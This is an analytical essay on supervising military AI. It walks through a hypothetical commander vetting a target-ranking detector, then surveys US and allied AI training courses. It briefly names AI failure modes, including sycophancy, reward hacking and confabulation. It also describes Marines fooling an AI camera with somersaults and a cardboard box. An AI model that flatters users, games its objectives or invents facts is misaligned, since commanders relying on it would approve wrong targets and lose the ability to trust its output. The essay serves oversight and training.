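In a hypothetical case, a task force moves from a desert to a forested coast. Its software detects military vehicles in drone video, adds 300 buildings from a database and ranks them all as possible targets. Higher headquarters wants 400 approved targets a day. The commander has four days before operations begin, and he starts by asking questions.

| Question | Answer | What the commander does |
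|---|---|---|
| Where did the developers test this version? | In deserts, with an older camera | Withholds approval until the staff run a local trial |
| How recent are the images of the buildings? | 30 of the 300 have none from the past year | Removes those 30 until someone takes new ones |
| What moves a target up the list? | Military value, and how often staffs approved similar targets | Has the supplier remove the approval score |
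| How many targets can the staff review properly? | 216 a day | Sets 216 as the limit and tells higher headquarters why |
| Who can suspend the software at night? | Nobody on duty | Gives the watch officer that authority |

The commander shouldn't authorise the list at all if reviewers can't see the original images, the supplier can change the model without telling him, or the staff have no independent way to check any of the results. He should treat "we don't know" as a bad answer until somebody finds out.

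Before the trial, the commander decides that at least 85 per cent of vehicle detections must be right, and asks for separate results for open ground and forest. The staff check 200 detections against a different sensor and reports from scouts, and find that only 120, or 60 per cent, are right. In the forest, 63 of 140 are right, or 45 per cent, which is below the minimum. On open ground, 57 of 60 are right. With only 60 cases, the true figure for open ground could be anywhere from about 86 to 98 per cent, but even the low end meets the minimum. The commander needs to set the minimum and the split beforehand because staff who search the results afterwards can nearly always find some group that passes.

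The commander authorises the list for 14 days, in two named districts and for one version of the software. The software may propose vehicles on open ground and the 270 buildings with recent images. A detection in the forest can be used to send a drone for another look, but not to add a target to the list. The trial hasn't shown how many vehicles the software misses, so he also keeps two analysts searching video without it.

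Each day a sergeant checks 20 random open-ground detections, and the watch officer suspends the software if four or more are wrong. If 95 per cent of detections are still right, this rule will cause a needless stop about once every two months. If accuracy has dropped to 70 per cent, the rule has an 89 per cent chance of stopping the software on the first day. A smaller drop, to 85 per cent, would trigger it on only about one day in three.

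On the ninth day, five of the 20 are wrong. The watch officer suspends the list, and the staff discover that the supplier installed an update overnight in breach of the authorisation. They restore the old version, repeat the check and resume the next morning. They lose most of a day and at least one general complains, but the rule works because the commander wrote it before anyone was in a hurry.

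### Checking results after the strikes

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. He told O'Connor in the Newsweek analysis of 26 November 2026 that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can repeat such errors faster. A force that doesn't assess the effects can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

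After a strike, assessors usually check whether the weapon hit where it was aimed and what it destroyed. A missile that accurately hits the wrong building passes that check. The review also has to cover whether the target was what it was listed as, and people who didn't approve the strike should make that judgment.

By the end of the second week, the task force has struck 500 targets. Reviewers take a random sample of 100, made up of 70 vehicles and 30 buildings, and compare each entry with imagery, intercepted signals and local reports from after the strike. They separately review every strike reported to have harmed civilians, because a random sample could miss the worst cases. If the trial and the daily reviews had worked as intended, about one target in the sample would have been wrong. The reviewers find that one vehicle and six buildings were wrong.

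The vehicle result is about what the trial predicted. The building result is disastrous, because six of the 30 were no longer in military use. All six had passed the commander's check because their images were less than a year old, but the images showed only that the buildings were standing, not who was in them. He should have asked when somebody last confirmed what each building was for. The trial couldn't have caught this, because it tested the vehicle detector and the fault was in the database. The force has struck about 120 other buildings, and if the error rate is the same, about 24 of those were wrong too. The commander takes all buildings off the list, orders a check of every one already struck, and reports the finding to the people who maintain the database, since other headquarters use the same records.

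This kind of review is hard to do honestly because it takes analysts away from finding new targets and can produce evidence against the people who order it. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the US military has admitted to its largest civilian-harm incidents in years but has still not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025. Better records would help. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a proposal to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to require records of the data and logic behind target selection. With such records, reviewers could see in minutes which entry put a building on the target list and who last changed it.

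Lewis also points out that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. After a review like this one, the commander can ask for specific features, such as a field showing when a person last confirmed each building's use, and a block on ranking any building where that field is empty.

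## What military AI education teaches now

The US armed forces teach many AI courses, from a 45-minute online course for every Marine to a 48-hour elective for mid-career officers. The published descriptions of these courses mainly cover how to use AI and what it can speed up, with little about how to notice when it is wrong. Commanders need to learn that software can fail without warning if they are to write stopping rules before an operation.

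### The 2020 plan and the arrival of GenAI.mil

The defence authorisation act for 2020 required the Pentagon to write an AI curriculum for service members in relevant jobs. The curriculum had to cover the technology's biases and weaknesses, among other subjects. The Pentagon responded in September 2020 with its *DoD AI Education Strategy*, which went further than the law by covering the whole workforce, including civilians.

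The strategy prioritized training for senior leaders and the teams that build AI products, because its main aim was to deliver AI quickly. The first pilot course enrolled 84 people who specify and buy equipment. Each service would train its ordinary users in a new system's strengths and limitations when the system reached them.

That plan suited systems that reach one group of users at a time, but GenAI.mil opened to the whole department at once. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* authorised all Marines to use it immediately, and the order to take a basic AI course came later. DefenseScoop reported that some people warned of a "seeming lack of rigorous training and evaluation processes" before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told practically all employees to use the platform.

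By March 2026, about 26,000 people had completed training and 1.2 million had used GenAI.mil, or about one trained person for every 46 users. These figures come from Parameter, a finance site and a weak source for military statistics. AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security* reports that Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in April that demand for training had exceeded expectations and that his office had greatly increased the number of classes, so the ratio has probably improved since March.

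### Training for every Marine and every user

The clearest requirement is the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), message 214/26, signed on 8 May. Every active-duty and reserve Marine, officer or enlisted, must finish the one-time online course by 31 December. The course takes about 45 minutes and introduces key concepts, practical applications and ways AI can support decisions, emphasising awareness over technical expertise. A spokesman told Task & Purpose that it also includes interviews with Marine experts about policy and operational use.

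The order's stated goal is for Marines to finish with an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" and so work faster. The phrase "risk-informed" could cover lessons about failure, but the order doesn't list any. The Marine Corps could base one on an experiment described in Task & Purpose, in which Marines got past an AI security camera by turning somersaults, walking behind a tree and crouching under a cardboard box. Five minutes on why that worked would be a memorable introduction to both distribution shift and enemy deception.

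Part of the course is practical and links to GenAI.mil. Marines who take it on a personal phone or laptop can't reach the platform, so they use a commercial chatbot instead. That is good enough for learning to write a prompt but less useful for learning when to doubt an answer, because the commercial chatbot may make different mistakes from the one they use at work. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year.

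The Pentagon also offers free GenAI.mil sessions to all employees. It says the sessions build confidence in using AI and help people realise its full potential. When it announced that ChatGPT would join the platform, it promised more training to help people learn the platform and fit AI into their daily work. Building confidence is a reasonable aim for a clerk who is afraid to try a chatbot, but the same lesson could do harm if the person already believes everything a chatbot writes.

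A required course for a wider group may follow. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, reported on 7 December that the department was creating "very basic" but compulsory AI training, citing Rebecca Morgan, who runs the academy of the department's counterintelligence and security agency. Graham adds that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board is developing the training. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*, reported that the department has made AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for cybersecurity staff. Air Force training command guidance (AETC, 2026) lists force-wide AI literacy as one of seven lines of effort.

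The National Guard, the part-time force organised by state, leaves AI training to the states while its national leaders settle on standards. National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026) describes several local efforts. Lieutenant Colonel Kelly Ihme of the Pennsylvania Air Guard teaches a beginners' course, AI 101, about twice a month. She tells students that a language model is "really, really good predictive math" and covers trust, ethics and responsibility before prompts. Her advanced course, AI 201, teaches seven thinking skills as questions for users to ask themselves as they work.

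Ihme also says she uses AI in fields she already knows well and wouldn't use it to learn quantum physics. The experiments on people working with AI support this advice, because people who were good at a task gained more from working with it. But the advice is hard to follow in a headquarters, where an officer often turns to AI because nobody on shift knows the subject.

How much Guard officers learn about AI depends partly on where they live. Michigan, for example, ran a three-day course in January 2026. Commanders and leaders of other state agencies attended the first two days, which covered how AI can support leadership. The third day was a practical workshop for junior officers and sergeants.

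### Courses for planners and commanders

Professional military education, the schools and courses that officers attend throughout their careers, gives AI more time. In July 2025 the School of Advanced Military Studies, which prepares mid-career Army officers to plan campaigns, tried a three-day module with ten and a half hours of class time. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) lists the module's subjects as AI theory, ethics, using AI tools and leading organisations that use them. Six students from the previous class wrote the module with help from two teachers, and the school adopted it almost unchanged.

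The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth tested an AI-enabled wargame in November 2025. Students and teachers first received two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding AI outputs, according to *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026). Then 32 students tried out courses of action against an AI agent that described the result of each turn. The students reviewed each description and sent back clarifications.

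In spring 2026 the Army Command and General Staff College added a 48-hour elective called AI Basics. Hauck (2026) reports in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* that 130 students took it and that nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience with AI in operations. Students first learned how language models work and how developers train them. Each student then built an agent to solve a problem for their next unit. The college plans to move some of the early lessons into the core course that all students take.

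Hauck compares the elective to basic training with a rifle, in which soldiers learn how the weapon works and "exactly what to do when the weapon malfunctions". Her account explains in some detail how the model works but doesn't describe a malfunction drill. The comparison is also limited because a jam is usually obvious when the rifle stops firing, while a model can invent a battalion's location and keep writing. Students would first need to learn how to tell that something has gone wrong.

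Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce, an instructor, says that anyone who can build an agent in this class will be able to build one on any of the armed forces' platforms. He is probably right, but the problem of replacing Claude in Maven suggests that knowledge of a model's mistakes transfers less well than the skill of building agents.

Senior leaders mostly attend short seminars. The catalogue of the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2023), offered executives two or three days of classes after three to eight hours of reading. One stated aim was for them to judge possible uses of AI by weighing its benefits and limitations, which is close to what a commander needs when deciding whether to authorise a system. Chase describes an earlier three-day course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for more than 30 American and foreign officials. At the other extreme, the U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2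 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Programs* (2026) sought nominations for Marines to work on AI projects at the Naval Postgraduate School in California.

### Australia, Britain and China

American courses also train allied officers. A British major took the module at the School of Advanced Military Studies, and a Zambian lieutenant colonel in the elective built an agent that helps soldiers understand doctrine. He valued the course partly because it could help allies start applying AI in similar ways. Because the course leaves things out, allies could also end up with the same gaps in their knowledge.

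The Royal Australian Air Force has a learning page about the arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Its two learning outcomes are to understand how the change widens access and to recognise how the Pentagon presents AI as a way to speed up operations and improve decisions. Neither outcome concerns the mistakes AI makes. One page can't represent all Australian training, but it shows how easily a lesson about AI can end up focusing on adoption.

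The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook*, a useful teaching tool that predates the current rush to teach AI, explains how a group can challenge a plan's assumptions and expose its blind spots. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) propose using AI to generate the opponents in such exercises. They argue that officers who face scripted enemies can learn how the exercise works instead of how to respond to an opponent who adapts. They also call for instructor training and continuous evaluation, so that the AI doesn't become a gimmick.

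Their proposal would use AI to train officers, which is different from training officers to supervise AI. An instructor could do both by giving students their own AI system and letting the opponent attack it with decoys, planted documents or vehicles that look civilian. Someone would also need to supervise the AI-generated opponent, because students could learn the wrong lesson if it made impossible moves, such as sending a brigade across a mountain range in an hour.

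The Chinese military newspaper warned about sycophancy, a failure that does not appear in the American course descriptions. But the article doesn't show what Chinese officers learn in class.

### Which failures the courses cover

The table compares seven American offerings based on their published descriptions. "Not stated" means that the description doesn't mention the subject, though the course may still teach it.

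| Course | Distribution shift | Enemy deception | Confabulation | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Automation bias | Practice in catching failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine basic course | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GenAI.mil user training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
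| Guard AI 101 and 201 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In part: trust and responsibility | Not stated |
| Advanced Military Studies module | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff college wargame | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In part: overriding outputs | In part: students review each output |
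| Staff college elective | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2023 executive courses | Not stated (limitations in general) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the descriptions mentions any of the six failures. Some of these omissions are probably harmless. The instructors at the staff college very likely tell students that language models make things up, because it is hard to spend 48 hours explaining how the models work without saying so. The omission of sycophancy and reward hacking is more worrying, because a student wouldn't learn about either just by learning to write prompts. Someone who asks leading questions gets agreeable answers and may conclude that the tool works well.

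Distribution shift may be missing because nearly all these courses are about language models, which schools teach because GenAI.mil gave everyone access to chatbots. Officers who will approve targets also need to understand image detectors, which fail in snow or forest for reasons a lesson on prompts won't cover. Training on particular systems such as Maven may fill the gap, as the 2020 strategy intended, but an officer could complete any of the general courses in the table without learning to ask where a detector's training images came from.

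The last column matters most. Students in the wargame reviewed real AI output under some time pressure, which is closer to supervising an AI system than anything else in the table. But Hauck doesn't mention any planted errors. Without them, students who find nothing wrong can't tell whether the output was sound or they missed something.

### Attendance, satisfaction and speed

The Marine Corps records each completion of its Basic AI Course in the Marine's training record. An administrative guide, Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, says the tracking is "for compliance, not credit". A commander can use these records to confirm that all 800 Marines in a battalion took the course, but not to find out whether any of them would question a grid reference that an AI system invented.

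Demand for voluntary training is high. A GenAI.mil workshop at Tinker Air Force Base, with sessions on prompts, agents and model behaviour, drew more people than its rooms could hold, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*.

Students also say the courses changed their minds. An armour officer at the School of Advanced Military Studies told Yandura, "by the end of the first day my thinking about AI had changed". The British major now regards AI as an imperative. Both came away more enthusiastic, and neither is quoted on anything he had learned to distrust. A course that made students better at judging when to trust AI would probably make them keener to use it for some tasks and warier of using it for others.

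The best testimony comes from Captain Regina Ebell, who said the wargame's most valuable lesson was to not accept the first answer. She was on the team that built the wargame's agent, so she had spent time testing and correcting it. Students who only played the game may have learned less.

Several accounts report speed. Students played nine turns of the wargame in a day, compared with about two in a game run with dice. The faster pace is an advantage for exploring options. Each turn took some 20 minutes and produced about a page and a half of output, so the students reviewed roughly 13 pages in three hours. Hauck says the agent exposed blind spots, but she doesn't describe a group that played the same scenario without it, so we can't tell from her account whether faster turns led to better plans.

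In the Guard, Captain Andrew Ward uses GenAI.mil to summarise personnel files before promotions and assignments. He says 20 files used to take three hours and now take about five minutes, but users have to check the results. If he spent three minutes comparing each summary with its file, the job would take about 65 minutes and still save nearly two hours. Skipping the checks would save about another hour, so it would look better if only time saved were measured, but a made-up reprimand could then prevent someone from being promoted.

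The elective counts the products its students build. Its instructors describe the 130 graduates as "Soldier developers", and a civil affairs officer took his agent with him to his next battalion. Hauck doesn't report how often any of the agents gave a wrong answer, though this would be easy to measure for some of them. For example, before anyone relies on the doctrine agent, it could be tested on 100 questions whose answers are in a manual.

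None of these accounts reports a test of judgement, in which people with and without the training face the same mixture of good and bad advice. The West Point experiment tested judgement but didn't evaluate a course. The Pentagon's 2020 strategy did call for assessment throughout, and in a self-assessment guide, CDAO tells organisations to ask how they measure the effectiveness of their AI training.

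### How to test a course

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that civilian studies can't reproduce the fatigue, danger and poor communications under which soldiers will use AI. He wants experiments in the Army's most realistic training: the combat training centres, where whole units fight a mock enemy for days, and the wargames at military schools.

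Experimenters would vary one condition at a time and record how it changes people's use of AI. A sleep-deprived staff might follow more bad advice than a rested one. The same recommendation might persuade more people when shown as a coloured symbol than as a confidence score. Hay draws a comparison with the Abrams tank, which has systems to keep it from overheating. The Army knows the tank's limits, but it doesn't know when a tired commander stops checking the AI's advice.

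He also describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either a paper checklist or an electronic one with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. Military exercises could therefore record how often staff officers question an output aloud, as well as how many bad decisions they make, since such discussion is one of a headquarters' safeguards.

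Training centres have drawbacks as places to run experiments. Each visiting brigade has only one commander and one staff, so researchers would learn little about the cause of any difference by comparing two brigades. They would get better evidence by varying conditions within each visit, for instance by planting errors on randomly chosen days. Commanders may also resist the experiments, because they come to practise fighting and many see the exercise as a judgement on their careers.

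A school could run a simpler test first. The staff college expects the number of students who leave with AI skills to nearly triple next year, to perhaps 380. It could assign half of them at random to an earlier term and half to a later one, then test everybody in between. Each student would get 40 recommendations, ten of them wrong, some weeks after the first group had finished. These invented results show why the test has to include good advice as well as bad:

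| Group | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Right advice rejected (of 30) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Trained with warnings | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Trained with practice failures | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The warnings reduced automation bias but made students reject so much good advice that they made more mistakes overall. The course would have looked successful in a test that included only bad advice. It might still be the right course for people who approve strikes. For every two cases of following bad advice it prevents, it causes five rejections of good advice, so it is worthwhile if following bad advice does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

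If the course cut the share of students who miss a particular planted error from 50 to 35 per cent, a useful improvement, a test with about 190 students in each group would have a more than 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing the students again a year later, in their new units, would cost more but would show whether the lesson lasted.

Incentives can also undermine training. An officer could pass every test at the staff college and still defer to the AI system because, as Hay points out, he can then say he used the most advanced tool available. The college can't remove that incentive, but the people who write his evaluations could.

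### Skills that AI can weaken

Students who use AI in the classroom can hand over the work that would have taught them to judge AI. In *AI in Military Education* (2026), Augier and Porchia, who teach at the Naval Postgraduate School, consider confabulation a well-known risk but think "cognitive offloading" may matter more. The term means leaving mental effort to AI and so thinking less about the problem.

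Work on military AI education borrows three distinctions from research on medicine. Never-skilling means that someone doesn't develop an essential skill because AI always did the task. Mis-skilling means that AI reinforces a wrong way of doing it, and de-skilling means that someone loses a skill they once had. A lieutenant who has always let a model draft his plans is an example of never-skilling. He may write excellent prompts and know all about confabulation, yet approve a plan that runs out of fuel on the second day, because he has never worked out a fuel requirement himself.

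These risks complicate the case for putting AI into every course. Augier and Porchia would still allow it in class, and argue that teachers who introduce it deliberately can reduce the risks while preparing students to work with it. Teachers could, for example, have students write their own plan before opening the model's, then explain each difference. This takes longer than planning only with the model or only without it, and schools that measure success by speed will find it hard to justify.

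Hay wants units to practise without AI, just as they already practise with a map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. This would also help a commander detect de-skilling. If his staff needed six hours to write a plan by hand last year and now need ten, he has evidence of de-skilling that he couldn't have got from a dashboard.

Augier and Porchia also cite Stanford researchers who found that language models confabulate more than 70 per cent of the time on some tasks. Students who memorise this figure will distrust a good tool, and after a first week of correct answers they may decide that the whole warning was exaggerated. A log of errors made by the model they use would stay useful for longer.

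### Short courses for everyone or long ones for a few

The main argument for a short universal course is that an AI-invented location usually enters a plan through an analyst or clerk who will never attend a staff college. GenAI.mil also has far more users than any school could teach in person. According to the Marine order, specialists also need informed colleagues and leaders. An officer who wants to slow down and check will find it easier if his sergeant knows why. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026) describes the aim as familiarising Marines with the tools, which 45 minutes is enough to do.

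Short courses can also lead to more missed errors if they increase use faster than they improve checking. Suppose a Marine asks a model ten questions a week, gets a wrong answer to one in 20, and catches 40 per cent of the errors. He misses about 15 errors a year. After a good course he catches 60 per cent, but the course also encourages him to ask 20 questions a week, so he misses about 20 errors a year. The course may still be worthwhile, because he also gets twice as much help from the model. But a course whose stated purpose is to motivate experimentation should be judged on how it changes both the help Marines get and the errors they miss.

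Weak evidence suggests that people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing about it. There is better evidence that warnings work less well than exposure to failures. A single session also goes out of date quickly. A Marine who took the course in May 2026 practised before ChatGPT and Grok were added to GenAI.mil, and the order doesn't require him to take it again.

Longer courses allow time for practice and can reach the officers who set the purpose and pace of an operation. If about 200,000 Marines take the basic course, they will spend about 150,000 hours on it in total. In the same number of hours, about 3,100 officers could take a 48-hour elective. Those officers would be a large share of the people who will command or plan for units using AI, but everyone else would get no training.

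A longer course isn't necessarily more relevant to commanders, however. The staff college elective is the longest in the table and spends much of its time on building agents. This gives the Army software it would otherwise have to buy, but a commander can supervise an agent well without being able to build one. RAND, a research institute that advises the Air Force, has also found limits to what general education for officers can do. Atkinson and Clague (2025) concluded in *Should U.S. Air Force Warrant Officers Attend Professional Military Education?* that it would not give warrant officers, the service's technical specialists, mastery of their technical fields.

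In August 2026 RAND proposed "stackable" certificates as an option between the two. Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) summarises the plan. Officers would take a series of short courses in AI, data and cyber operations that add up to a higher qualification. Each course would suit a particular career field, and people could take it at their units shortly before they needed the skill. RAND also suggests considering the certificates in promotions and assignments.

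Certificates would suit a subject that changes every few months, because the Air Force could replace one unit of the course without rewriting the rest. They could also become another record of attendance, especially once promotions depend on them. RAND found a lack of assessments of stackable certificates in military or government organisations, so it recommends that the Air Force run pilot programmes and check the results before expanding them. The Marine Corps made its course compulsory for everyone without publishing such a check.

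Course length may matter less than whether students ever catch a model being wrong. The Marine course already includes practical work with a chatbot. Students could spend ten of its 45 minutes asking the chatbot where a made-up battalion is, asking it the same question about a plan twice while stating opposite preferences, and comparing a report with a summary that leaves out an important fact. Officers who will authorise AI systems need the longer version, in which they use a detector that works in one terrain and fails in another, and decide when to switch it off. The intermediate and advanced Marine courses are still in development, so their designers could include the exercises and a test of whether the exercises work.
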